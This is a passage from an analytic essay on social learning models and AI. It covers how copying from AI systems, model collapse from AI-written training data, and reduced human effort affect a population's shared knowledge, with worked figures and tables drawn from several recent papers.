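| 0.05 | 68% | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 32% | 0.86 |
| 0.15 | 19% | 0.79 |
| above 0.21 | 0% | 0.70 |

In this example, checking is useful only if it costs less than 70% as much as finding out, and everybody will do it only if it costs less than about 12% as much. The second limit is lower when the environment changes less often. If u were 0.01, plain copiers could enter the population as soon as checking cost more than 0.007, because bad copies would be too rare to be worth looking for.

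Copied code is easy to check. When a programmer pastes in a fix and the program crashes, she knows within seconds that the fix is bad, even if she has no idea what a good one would be. Her k is close to zero, while c may be an afternoon. Because online programming contests score every attempt, contestants can copy heavily and still choose what has worked best. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that only 3.8% of entries consisted of at least half new lines, and that half of all entries were very similar to the current leader.

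Even here, running the program catches only some faults. A fix can stop the crash and still corrupt a file once a month or leave a security hole. If a check catches only half of the bad copies, its value halves, and the limit of 0.035 drops to 0.0175. Tests that would catch the rest take time to write, and the programmer has to understand the problem fairly well to write them, which is much of the work she hoped to avoid.

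Suppose a student asks which profession to train for and won't know for ten years whether the advice was good. She can't follow the advice and investigate for herself only if it fails, because by then the ten years will have passed. Even then, she will find it hard to judge the advice, since she won't know how the alternatives would have turned out. Conditional social learning doesn't help, because she would have to recognise just as early that her own conclusion had failed.

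She could instead copy people who took similar advice ten years ago and did well. But if the right choice changes with probability 0.05 a year, what was right for them is still right for her with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. That is less than the 0.70 she would get from working it out herself, which reduces her payoff by 0.3. Slow feedback therefore delays the check and also means that answers are old by the time they pass it.

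Today she can examine the reasoning behind the advice by checking whether the salary figures are current, whether the demand forecast is based on evidence, and whether someone with no stake in the matter agrees. Doing this properly takes nearly as much effort as forming her own view, so her k is close to c and well above the 0.21 at which critical learning stops being worthwhile. She again has to choose between trusting the advice and doing the work herself.

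Experience may not teach people whom to trust. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) argues that people acquire rules such as copying the majority or successful people through ordinary learning from reward. If that is right, they should develop worse rules for choices whose results they learn a decade later or never than for choices whose results they learn soon.

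Many decisions are harder to check than the program but easier than the choice of profession, and people can sometimes make them easier to check. The student could take a term of evening classes to find out whether she likes the subject, though she would not learn whether anyone will pay her for it in ten years.

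## A population that copies from one AI system

In the models described so far, people or animals copy one another. Collins and colleagues added an AI system to Rogers' model in a January 2025 preprint, and the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* published the final version in 2026.

The preprint describes 1,000 simulated agents in a world that changes with probability 0.01 at each step. An agent with the right behaviour survives the step with probability 0.93, and any other agent with probability 0.85. New agents replace those that die and nearly always inherit a survivor's way of learning. An agent that learns individually succeeds with probability 0.66, which a penalty for learning lowers to about 0.63. Copying a random agent or the AI carries no penalty. The AI takes on the population's average at the end of every step, so if 60% of the agents have the right behaviour,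 it gives the right answer with probability 0.6.

In the long run, the population's level of right behaviour settled at 0.58, with or without the AI. A population where everybody learns alone reaches the same level (0.63 times the survival rate of 0.93). The level didn't change when Collins and colleagues increased the penalty for copying other agents or made such copying less reliable, either of which made the AI relatively more attractive.

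An AI that averages the population is as accurate as a randomly chosen person. Let R be the share of people who were right in the previous period. Copying either a random person or the AI gives the right answer with probability a = (1 − u)R. In the long run, R = h + (1 − h)a, and solving for a gives the same formula as in Rogers' model. The equilibrium in the running example therefore still has 12% learners and an average payoff of 0.70.

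The 0.58 needs careful interpretation, though, because Collins and colleagues treat the cost of learning as a lower chance of success. In their model, the share of agents who are right therefore rises and falls with the payoff, whereas in the running example copying lowers that share even though the payoff stays at 0.70. If the main cost of learning is time, an AI of this kind could leave people no worse off on average but less often right.

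### Withholding an answer and rejecting one

Collins and colleagues tested two rules for relying on the AI. The first made the AI unavailable whenever copying it was expected to succeed less often than learning alone. Agents used the AI much less, but the long-run level stayed the same. The second, critical social learning, let agents learn for themselves when they noticed that the AI's answer was wrong. This raised the level at all three rates of change they tried (0.01, 0.1 and 0.5), though it helped less when the world changed very quickly.

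Withholding the AI still leaves each agent with a single attempt. The population's success rate is then a weighted average of the AI's accuracy and the 0.63 success rate of agents who learn alone. Because the AI's accuracy reflects the population's previous average, the population's rate cannot exceed 0.63. An agent who can reject the AI's answer, however, gets a second attempt, which raises its chance of success to about 0.84 if the AI is right with probability 0.58. The AI then copies a population that is right more often, so its next answers are more accurate.

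The finding that withholding makes no difference seems less general than the gain from rejecting bad answers. In the running example, suppose everybody uses the AI unless its expected accuracy, judged by how many people were right in the previous period, is below 0.70. When the world changes, everybody copies the outdated answer for one period and earns nothing. The AI's expected accuracy then falls below 0.70, so everybody learns alone in the next period and earns 0.70, after which the AI is right again. The average payoff is about 0.94, compared with 0.985 for critical learners who check for free.

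Keeping people away from an outdated AI can help when learning alone is laborious but reliable, provided someone measures the AI's performance. It can't help in the simulation, because more than a third of attempts to learn alone fail and copying passes those failures on.

### How often the AI should update

In another set of runs, the AI updated only at some steps, and all agents were critical learners. Above a certain frequency, updating more often made almost no difference. When updates were too rare, the level fell, and it fell more when the world changed faster.

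In the running example, let r be the probability that the AI updates after a period, and suppose checking is free and new people face the question each period. The AI's answer is then wrong in a share u / (1 − (1 − u)(1 − r)) of periods, and in those periods everybody has to give up c = 0.3 to find the right answer.

| Chance of an update after each period (r) | Average payoff, u = 0.05 | Average payoff, u = 0.01 |
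|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 2% | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Updating the AI half as often makes little difference, because most updates would have brought nothing new. At an update rate of 10%, people work out the same new answer in about ten successive periods before the AI can pass it on. Critical learners never do worse than 0.70, because they can always work out the answer themselves. But they repeat much of that work when the AI updates slowly.

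### If using the AI weakens people's own learning

All of this assumes that people who have relied on the AI for years can learn on their own as well as before. Collins and colleagues dropped that assumption in a version of the model where each use of the AI cuts an agent's own chance of learning successfully by a tenth. An agent that is always right survives for about 14 steps on average. If it consulted the AI at every step, its chance of succeeding alone would fall from 0.63 to about 0.14.

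Critical learners with no other source to copy then settled at a lower level than critical learners who kept their full ability. If few learners can still find the new answer after a change, the AI has few right answers to copy, so it also recovers slowly.

When agents could also copy other agents, at a higher penalty, the population stayed at its high level. Agents that copied other agents kept their ability to learn, and this habit spread. In another run, a population that had fallen to the low level recovered after it phased out the AI.

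The simulation's assumptions make this recovery less reassuring than it looks. Copying a person does not reduce an agent's ability in the simulation, but a programmer who always asks a colleague gets no more practice than one who always asks an AI assistant. New agents also start with full ability, so the damage disappears as old agents die. Differences in survival move the simulated population away from the AI, whereas a person whose ability is slipping may have no reason to change her habits while the AI's answers are good, and by the time they fail it is late to start practising. Collins and colleagues give no measurement to support the figure of a tenth, so the simulation shows how a loss of ability would spread through a population but not how large the loss is.

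### Several AI systems and a guide to choosing among them

In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) extended the simulation to three AI systems. One averaged the agents who had copied in the previous step, another averaged those who had learned individually, and the third averaged all agents. Agents also differed in how well they learned alone. When agents chose at random among the AI systems and other agents, the population reached 0.578, almost the same as the old level.

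Bhatt and colleagues then added an orchestrator, a program that tracks how well each source has performed and assigns every agent a way of learning. It had to work with agents that could copy only the five neighbours on either side of them, and with one of the AI systems always unavailable. The level rose to 0.926. If they measured the level as Collins and colleagues did, the maximum is 0.93, so nearly every agent had the right behaviour nearly all the time.

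This gain has to come from choosing well, for instance by sending good learners to investigate and directing others to sources that are currently right. Adding more AI systems doesn't explain it, because each is still an average, no more accurate than the group behind it. Bhatt and colleagues compared orchestration only with random choice, and did not test an orchestrator with a single AI. Their orchestrator also learns from a running count of right and wrong answers, so somebody has to find out promptly which answers were right. It could not learn this way from a question like which profession to choose.

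They also tested whether people choose well without such help. Eighty participants answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and could hand any question to an AI, a language model much weaker than today's, or to a person of average ability. They earned 10 points for a right answer, but lost 3 points for using the AI and 7 for using the person, and had to accept the helper's answer. Participants got 58% right, slightly less than the 60% scored by a pilot group with no helpers. The drop was largest on elementary and high-school questions, where the AI was worse than the average participant, so some people evidently handed over questions they could have answered themselves.

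Participants answered 61% of questions correctly with the orchestrator's suggestions, and 65% when they had to hand over their next question of the same kind after a mistake. These differences are small, but they give little support to the idea that people will sort good sources from bad ones without guidance.

### When everybody already has all the evidence

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about updating in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. They find that an AI that updates too quickly can make a population's beliefs worse. They build on the DeGroot model, a standard account of how opinions spread through a network. Each person starts with one noisy but unbiased estimate of a fixed quantity, such as the risk of a drug, and gets no further evidence. At each step, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of those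 they listen to, until everyone agrees.

The best possible consensus is the plain average of the original estimates, since they are all equally informative. The actual consensus usually differs because people listen mostly to their own group. Suppose one group is twice as large as another, and links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups. The larger group's estimates should have 67% of the weight in the consensus, but they get 76% under the formula of Acemoglu and colleagues.

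The AI enters as one more source. At each step its output becomes

ρ × (its previous output) + (1 − ρ) × (a weighted average of people's current estimates),

and people mix this output into their own estimates. A low ρ means fast updating. Suppose the AI gives the larger group 67% of the weight in its training data, exactly its share of the population. The formula then gives the larger group the following weight in the consensus, depending on how much each group relies on the AI:

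| | Both groups give the AI 30% weight | Larger group 5%, smaller group 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 76% |
| Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | 71% | 80% |
| Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) | 68% | 72% |

In the right-hand column, the smaller group listens mainly to an AI that mostly reflects the larger group, while the larger group hardly listens to it. A fast AI passes on opinions that already give the larger group too much weight, which makes the consensus worse than it would be without the AI. A slow AI stays close to its first output, which it formed from the original estimates before people had influenced each other.

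A developer can't know exactly how segregated the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. Given this uncertainty, Acemoglu and colleagues prove in their main theorem that if updating is faster than a threshold, essentially no choice of training weights improves the consensus in every situation they consider, while below the threshold some choices do. This doesn't mean that fast updating always harms learning, because they also prove that if the developer knows the situation, some training weights help at any speed, as fair weights do in the left-hand column.

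Giving the smaller group extra weight in training is not a reliable correction either. When people rely on the AI only a little, the extra weight improves the consensus at moderate levels of segregation. At low segregation it overcorrects, and at high segregation the two groups influence each other too little to keep the AI's bias in check.

Acemoglu and colleagues then compare one global AI with local ones. Each of two groups has first-hand evidence about only one of two topics, as a town might about its own hospital. Each local AI covers one topic and trains on the group that knows about it, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Local AIs improve beliefs on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a global AI that uses the same training weights for both topics makes beliefs about at least one topic worse, because giving more weight to the group that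 knows about one topic means giving less to the group that knows about the other.

The proof is sound, but the comparison favours local AIs. The model matches them in advance to the people who know the topic, and it does not let the global AI vary its weights by topic. It also treats a group without evidence as holding a definite belief of zero, which pulls the average down in a way that "don't know" would not. A large language model can draw mainly on medical writing for medical questions and on programmers' writing for code. To the extent that it does, it behaves like a collection of local AIs, and the result is weak evidence against it.

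### Why the models disagree about speed

Fast updating helps in one model and can hurt in the other because the models differ in where new text comes from. In the simulation of Collins and colleagues, the world keeps changing and some agents keep observing it, so old answers lose value and each update can add something nobody knew before. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the truth never changes and all the evidence arrives at the start. People's later beliefs only rework the same estimates, so an AI that keeps updating counts repeated information as new evidence.

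The agents in the update runs could also tell when an answer was wrong and correct it before the AI copied them, whereas people in the DeGroot model can't check anything. Collins and colleagues' model also has no groups that could be given too much weight, so a fast AI can't amplify that kind of imbalance.

Both results can therefore hold for the same AI system on different questions. Fast updating is better for a question like how a function behaves in this month's version of a software library. Slow updating may be better for the long-term risk of an old drug, if no new trials have appeared and people are only repeating what they have read. Ideally an AI would take in new observations quickly and repeated opinions slowly, but the date on a piece of text doesn't show whether it contains a new observation or a repeated opinion.

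### What an averaging AI leaves out

Averaging, as Collins and colleagues define it, loses the main advantage of consulting many people at once. If 101 people independently answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. In their simulation, if all 1,000 agents learned alone and succeeded 63% of the time, the most common answer would almost always be right. An AI that reported that answer would be far more accurate than one that reproduced the average.

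This advantage shrinks as people come to depend on it. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* points out that a majority is reliable only if its members formed their opinions independently, which they stop doing once they copy the majority.

In the running example, an AI that gave everyone the most common answer of the previous period would keep giving the old answer after a change. With 12% learners, 12% of people would have the new answer and 88% the old one. The AI would repeat the old answer, and the copiers would keep it in the majority. The AI would switch to the new answer only if more than half of the population learned individually. Real language models fall somewhere between reproducing the spread of human opinion and reporting the most common view, so neither calculation describes them exactly.

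A real assistant can also lower c, for example by explaining an error message so that the programmer can find the fault herself. Collins and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise many people's views for someone who would otherwise hear only a few. They separately simulate an AI that learns directly from the world, so it is no longer limited to what the population knows.

The simulation also favours the AI by giving it access at every step to the behaviour of all 1,000 agents, including those that have just discovered something. Real models depend on what people publish, and Collins and colleagues themselves note that developers often train models on whatever data is easiest to get. If the people who still investigate stop publishing what they find, the AI keeps averaging older answers.

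## Who supplies the fresh data that AI models copy

In those simulations, the AI copies people directly. Real language models learn from text, and models now write some of it. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language web pages in July 2026, and on more than a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) included other languages and corrected for detection software's errors. It estimated the share at about 24% in August 2026, rising by eight percentage points a year.

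Training on such text can lead to model collapse, the gradual degradation of models that learn from the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each round of training, performance declined only slightly.

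Rare content disappears first because each generation learns from only a sample of what the previous one could have produced. Suppose a word occurs once in a text of 30,000 words, and a new text of the same length is made by drawing words at random according to their frequencies in the old one. There is a 37% chance that the new text lacks the word, and if it does, the word can't return in later texts drawn only from that one. A word that occurs ten times in the old text would be missing from about one in 22,000 new texts.

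In the most damaging version of this process, each model's output replaces all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the earlier data with adding the output to it. They trained small language models on children's stories, then trained later models on stories the earlier ones wrote. Errors on held-out stories grew when the new stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them.

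A simpler mathematical version explains the difference. If data are replaced, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the output of generation i is only about 1/i of the total and adds error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original children's stories, so in this experiment it was keeping the original text that helped, whoever wrote it.)

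In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) consider a catastrophic decline unlikely because developers keep their old data, though they expect some rare content to disappear. They also found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, which explains why researchers looking at the same graph have disagreed about whether a model had collapsed.

Old text preserves rare words, but people still have to write about whatever is new. Most research on model collapse takes this supply of new writing as given. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, treats it as a choice, because people can ask the model instead of finding things out themselves. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024) earlier modeled users who leave a forum for an AI service that learns from that forum, and found that all of them can end up worse off. Le connects the problem to Rogers' paradox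 and calculates how many people have to keep finding things out themselves.

### Lost answers and stale answers

Le distinguishes two ways in which copying loses knowledge. The first is lossy transmission, in which knowledge disappears because copies are imperfect, even though the world has not changed. Suppose an old Stack Overflow thread explains a fix and adds that it fails on one unusual type of server. A model trained on the thread may often repeat the fix but rarely include the warning. If the next model learns mainly from those answers, it may omit the warning entirely, even though the warning is still true. Le takes this idea from Joseph Henrich's account of how small populations lose skills.

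The second is staleness, the mechanism in Rogers' model, where an accurate copy becomes outdated because the world changes. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked a model whose training text ended in September 2022 who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. It named Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. Across the six models they tested, signs of uncertainty in the output were barely better than chance at predicting whether a fact had changed. A user therefore can't count on a stale answer sounding less confident than a correct one.

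Le puts both losses into one equation. Let q be the share of some body of knowledge that a model holds, such as a set of facts or rare words. Then for the next model in the line,

next q = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q.

Here φ is the probability that fresh data supply a given item, σ is the probability that a copy preserves the item when fresh data don't supply it, and u is the rate of change, as before. An item survives either if people have just written about it, or if the previous model held it, the copy preserved it, and it is still true.

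In the long run, q settles at φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)). With φ = 0.3, σ = 0.9 and u = 0.05, this is about 0.75. It would rise to 0.90 if copying were perfect (σ = 1), or to 0.81 if the world never changed (u = 0). If φ is zero, q falls to zero unless copying is perfect and the world never changes.

### Rare words over twelve generations

Le first tested lossy transmission on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. The main model chose each word from counts of which words follow which, using at most the two preceding words. It was simple enough for Le to measure exactly what it retained. Each generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks, partly fresh sentences from the book and partly text from the previous model. The table gives the share of the first generation's rare words (those outside the book's 1,000 most frequent) still present after twelve generations.

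| Fresh text in each generation | Rare words kept, Darwin | Rare words kept, Melville | Supplied by the fresh text alone, Darwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 18% | – |
| 10% | 49% | 47% | 15% |
| 30% | 75% | 73% | 40% |
| 50% | 86% | 87% | 60% |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | 100% | – |

A little fresh text has a large effect because copying preserves much of what earlier fresh text supplied. A calculation based on random sampling alone, not fitted to the results, predicted the share of rare words to within three percentage points in every generation, so the loss in these simple models comes almost entirely from rare words not being drawn.

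OPT-125m behaved differently, keeping 59% of its rare words after ten generations of training only on model output, compared with the 33% expected from sampling alone. Le restarted every generation from Meta's original weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which already encoded a large vocabulary from OPT's first training. Each generation therefore began with that vocabulary intact, even if earlier generations had lost some of it.

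Developers often filter model-written text before training on it, but a filter can make the loss worse if it favours what is already common. When Le kept only the half of OPT's output that OPT itself rated most probable, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% for a random half. A filter that checks text against the world, for example by running code, adds outside information and should do better, though Le did not try one.

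### Two thousand people who move house

Losing a rare word doesn't make what a model has copied false. Le also trained models on text whose subject matter shifted from one generation to the next. They mostly lacked the new words, but little of what they had copied became wrong, so testing for staleness required facts that change.

Le therefore invented 2,000 people, assigned each to one of 50 cities with real-sounding names, and wrote sentences stating where they lived. In each generation's text, a few people appeared hundreds of times, while half of the 2,000 appeared only about once. Between generations, each person moved to another city with probability u. Le trained the language model OPT-125m on a mixture of current sentences and the previous model's output, then tested which city it named for each person. An answer counted as stale if it named a city where the person used to live.

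In one design, every generation restarted from Meta's original weights. In the other, it inherited its predecessor's weights and continued from there. These are the results with 30% fresh text, averaged over generations six to ten:

| Rate of change (u) | Restart: right | Restart: stale | Inherit: right | Inherit: stale | All text fresh: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
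| 0.05 | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

When nobody moves, none of the restarted models' answers are stale, but the models still lose most of what they would have learned from fully fresh text. Lossy transmission causes all of this loss. As people move more often, the restarted models become less accurate and give more stale answers. Models trained only on fresh text lose little accuracy, because their text always describes the present.

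Inherited weights retain facts from earlier generations, which helps a lot in a fixed world and less in a changing one. Models that inherited weights gave more stale answers than restarted models but were still right more often at every rate of change Le tried. They were worse, however, at predicting rare words in ordinary prose, as tested on summaries of research papers written after OPT's original training. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading model that had started from its predecessor's weights, so the inheriting design may have little bearing on current practice.

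To test the equation, Le estimated φ and σ from the restarted models in the fixed world, put in the known u, and predicted accuracy in the changing worlds. The predictions were off by an average of about two percentage points for people who appeared a few times in the text, and by one point for those who appeared about once. The method failed for the most frequently mentioned people, whose cities the models rarely lost, and it described the inheriting models poorly. It therefore works for less common facts of one kind in one small model. Real facts are connected, and some change much faster than others, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems.

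### When people can ask the model instead

In the experiments, Le chose how much fresh text each generation received. The next step lets the population decide. Each period is now one release of the model. A share h of people find out the facts they need at cost c and are always right. The rest ask the current model for free and are right with probability a. People write down what they found or what the model told them, and their writing trains the next release, together with some text that comes straight from the model. Let m be the share of this model-written text. The fresh share of the training data is then

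f = (1 − m)h.

Suppose for now that copying is faithful, and that the model gives each answer as often as its training text does. A statement in that text is right if it is fresh or if it repeats a right answer, and it is still right at the next release with probability 1 − u. The accuracy of the next release is therefore

next a = (1 − u)(f + (1 − f)a).

Once accuracy stops changing, this gives a = (1 − u)f / (u + (1 − u)f), which is Rogers' formula with f in place of h. People again switch between asking the model and finding out for themselves until both have the same average payoff, so the model's accuracy settles at 1 − c. In the running example, this accuracy requires about 12% fresh data, and the average payoff is 0.70, the same as without the model.

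The model's long-run accuracy therefore depends on how hard it is for people to manage without it. If the model improved but c stayed the same, people would learn less and the model's long-run accuracy would not change.

Imperfect copying increases the fresh data needed. If a copy preserves an answer with probability 0.9, the required share of fresh data rises from 12% to 29%. The share would be 19% even if nothing ever changed, because people would still have to replace what copying loses.

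Model-written text also raises the share of people who have to find out for themselves. That share is the required fresh share divided by 1 − m, where m is the share of training text that models write. In the running example, it is 12% if people write all the training text, 25% if models write half of it, and 61% if models write 80%. If models write more than 88%, the model would be right less than 70% of the time even if everybody found out for themselves, so nobody would gain by asking it.

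The surveys of the web don't measure m directly, because people may use AI to polish reports of their own discoveries, or write by hand what a chatbot told them.

Le simulated this loop with 4,000 people and 4,000 facts, and the results matched the formulas, but Le has not tested it with trained models or real users. The simulation also shows that somebody has to write about each fact, a requirement the simple formula leaves out. Each simulated person writes about one fact chosen at random, so 37% of facts receive no human text between releases and keep their old answers. This raises the required share of learners from 12% to about 19%.

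By the same reasoning, if only one person in ten wrote anything, the model's accuracy would stay below 0.70 even if everybody found things out for themselves. Real writers don't choose their subjects at random. A programmer, for example, is more likely to write about a library that has just changed. That should considerably reduce the amount of writing needed, as long as people still publish.

Like Rogers' model, Le's assumes that a wrong answer harms only the person who uses it. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, drop that assumption by having people work in pairs and share the benefit of what they produce. Using AI takes less effort, but the quality of AI work falls as more people use it. People adopt AI until it gives them the same payoff as doing the work themselves, but each also receives half the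 value of a partner's work, which has become worse on average. With one set of values from the paper, the average payoff falls from 2.5 without AI to 2.25 with it. Baumann and colleagues prove that the average payoff always falls when people would have done the work without AI and some still do it themselves after AI arrives. However, they assume the decline in quality, and their model includes neither a changing world nor text from which a new release could learn.

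### Who gains when costs differ

In Le's basic model, everybody has the same c. Suppose instead that c is spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, which keeps the average at 0.3, and that 30% of the training text comes from AI models. People with a low c still find things out themselves, and the others ask the AI. The two groups divide at c = 0.19, where both options have the same payoff, so the AI is right 81% of the time. The average payoff is 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the AI.

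The gains go to people who find it hard to learn alone. Somebody with c = 0.5, perhaps a beginner, now earns 0.81 instead of 0.50. An experienced programmer with c = 0.1 earns 0.90 either way, even though she is one of the roughly 32% whose discoveries keep the model accurate.

The average gain shrinks as the share of model-written text grows, because people who find it harder to gather fresh data then have to gather some of it. Accuracy falls from 0.84 when models write none of the text to 0.76 when they write 60% of it.

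### If the model repeats the majority view

So far the model has given each answer in proportion to how often its training text contains it. Le also simulated a model that always gives the most common answer. The training text contained nine statements of each fact, and all nine became wrong when the fact changed. The model then kept giving the wrong answer until a new training text contained at least five correct statements.

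Accuracy still settled at 0.70, but the share of fresh text needed to reach it rose from 12% to 32%. About 12% of releases still have to pick up the new answer. When 32% of the text is fresh, at least five of nine statements are fresh by chance about 12% of the time.

The figure of 32% therefore depends on having only nine statements. Majorities that arise by chance become rarer as the number of statements grows, so the required share would approach half for a widely discussed fact. The most widely discussed facts would be the hardest to correct, unless developers gave newer statements more weight.

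### When checking pays

People can also check the model's answers and work out their own only when the model is wrong. As with copying from people, checking has a higher payoff than just asking only if its cost, k, is below (1 − a)(1 − c). With k = 0.05, a checker would get 0.86 while those around her got 0.70, so checking spreads. Because checkers write down correct answers, the model's next release is more accurate, and the average payoff rises to about 0.93, the same as when people copy each other.

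Le proves that the resulting mix of people who check and people who simply ask is stable, and that those who always find out without asking disappear from the population. In Le's calculations, the population reached the same average payoff from four different starting mixtures.

Checking also makes the population much less sensitive to model-written text. If people write all the training text, 68% of them check at equilibrium. If models write 30% of it, about 98% check, and the average payoff is still 0.93. Above that share, everybody checks and the average payoff falls, but only to 0.92 when models write half the text and 0.89 when they write 80%.

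These figures are based on the assumptions that checks are always correct and that checkers publish what they find. If a programmer corrects her AI assistant's faulty bug fix but doesn't publish the correction, her own program works, but the next version of the model is still trained on the same mistake.

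## How AI advice can reduce the effort that builds shared knowledge

In the models so far, a person either finds out the whole answer or takes it from someone else. Most decisions need a mixture. A doctor, for example, combines what medicine knows about a disease with what she observes in one patient. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build a model around this mixture and find that very accurate AI advice can leave people worse off in the long run than they were without it. (Two of the three also worked on the model of an AI that averages opinions, which is separate from this one.)

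### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

General knowledge is useful to a whole community, like knowing which bacteria cause a disease and which drugs kill them. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a patient's symptoms and condition. In the model, a person has to judge both, and being right about both is worth 1. General knowledge may be worth something alone, since a doctor who knows medicine can give basic treatment without a careful examination. Context-specific knowledge alone is worth nothing, because a doctor can't treat symptoms whose cause she doesn't understand.

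People usually gain knowledge about their own problem and general knowledge that others can use through the same effort. A doctor who works through a puzzling case learns what is wrong with her patient and a little about how the disease behaves, which other doctors can use. Her contribution adds too little to the community's knowledge to affect her own decisions, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work. This is a learning externality, as in Rogers' model, but here it affects how much effort people make as well as whether they make any.

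Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured as precision (one divided by the variance of the community's error). It changes from one period to the next according to

next X = 1 / (1/(X + λE) + Σ²).

E is the total effort of everyone who shares the knowledge, and λ is how much public information a unit of effort yields. New information raises the stock from X to X + λE. The world then drifts, for example when new diseases appear, which adds Σ² to the variance. This drift corresponds to u, the rate of change in Rogers' model.

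Suppose X = 3, which makes people right about the general part of a question 92% of the time, and Σ² = 0.2. If effort adds 4.5, the stock rises to 7.5 and drift brings it back to exactly 3. If effort adds only half as much, the stock falls until it levels off at about 2.4. A fixed cut in effort therefore lowers general knowledge without destroying it. The danger comes from people reducing their effort further as general knowledge declines.

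### Why advice lowers effort and pooling raises it

If general knowledge has no value alone, a person's expected payoff is

(chance of being right about the general part) × (chance of being right about her own case) − (cost of effort).

Her effort improves only the second chance in the formula. AI advice tailored to her situation improves the same chance, and each further improvement is worth less. If the AI already gets her case right most of the time, an hour of her own work adds little, so she works less. The community then gains less new general knowledge, and the next generation starts with a smaller stock. That lowers the first chance, which makes effort even less worthwhile, because understanding one's own case is of little use without general knowledge.

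Pooling people's findings better has the opposite effect. If more people share what they find, the same effort by each person adds more to shared knowledge. The first chance rises and learning about one's own case becomes more worthwhile, so people work harder. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that better pooling always raises the long-run average payoff in their model.

### When knowledge collapse is stable

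Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. In the model, the burden of effort e is eᵅ/α, so the elasticity is 1/(α − 1). When α is closer to 1, the burden of each extra unit of effort rises more slowly, so people respond more strongly to changes in the reward.

The critical elasticity is 4. When the stock of general knowledge is small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter and the reward for effort to about 71%. With an elasticity of 3, people then make about 35% of their former effort, which is more than the quarter needed, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 5, they make only about 18%, so the stock keeps shrinking. Knowledge collapse is therefore stable above 4, because once general knowledge is nearly gone, nobody has enough reason to rebuild it.

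A second stable outcome with plenty of general knowledge can exist alongside collapse. A tipping point separates the two. A community that starts above it settles at the high level, and one that starts below it loses its general knowledge. More accurate AI advice raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until they meet, after which every community loses its general knowledge.

Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate their parameters, so the table applies their equations to invented values: an elasticity of 5, the drift of 0.2 used above, and people who spend about 0.12 on effort when there is no AI. General knowledge keeps declining if the share of people who are right about the general part is below the tipping point.

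| Right about own case with AI and no effort | Effort compared with no AI | Right about the general part | Tipping point | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (no AI) | 100% | 92% | below 1% | 0.66 |
| 70% | 68% | 90% | below 1% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 38% | 86% | 1% | 0.71 |
| 85% | 18% | 80% | 7% | 0.69 |
| 88% | 4% | 65% | 28% | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | always declines | 0 |

The payoff peaks when the AI is right about 80% of the time. Up to that point, people gain mainly by saving effort. Beyond it, they have little effort left to save and are already right about their own case 87% of the time, so more accurate advice adds little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage than the last.

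The harm takes time to appear, so anyone judging the AI by its early results would recommend it. If the 90% AI is introduced to a community with its full stock of general knowledge, the average payoff rises from 0.66 to 0.83 in the first period. It then falls to 0.76, 0.71, 0.67 and, in the fifth period, 0.64, which is lower than before the AI.

With an elasticity below 4 there is no tipping point, and some general knowledge survives at any finite accuracy. But Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the long-run payoff still has a single peak and approaches zero as the advice approaches perfection. (The proof requires that people know a modest amount about their own case before making any effort, and the peak can lie at no AI at all.)

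### Limiting the accuracy of advice

The proposed remedy is to add random noise to AI advice to make it less accurate. Regulators would first suppress the advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers. They would then allow it again but permanently cap its accuracy at the level with the highest long-run payoff.

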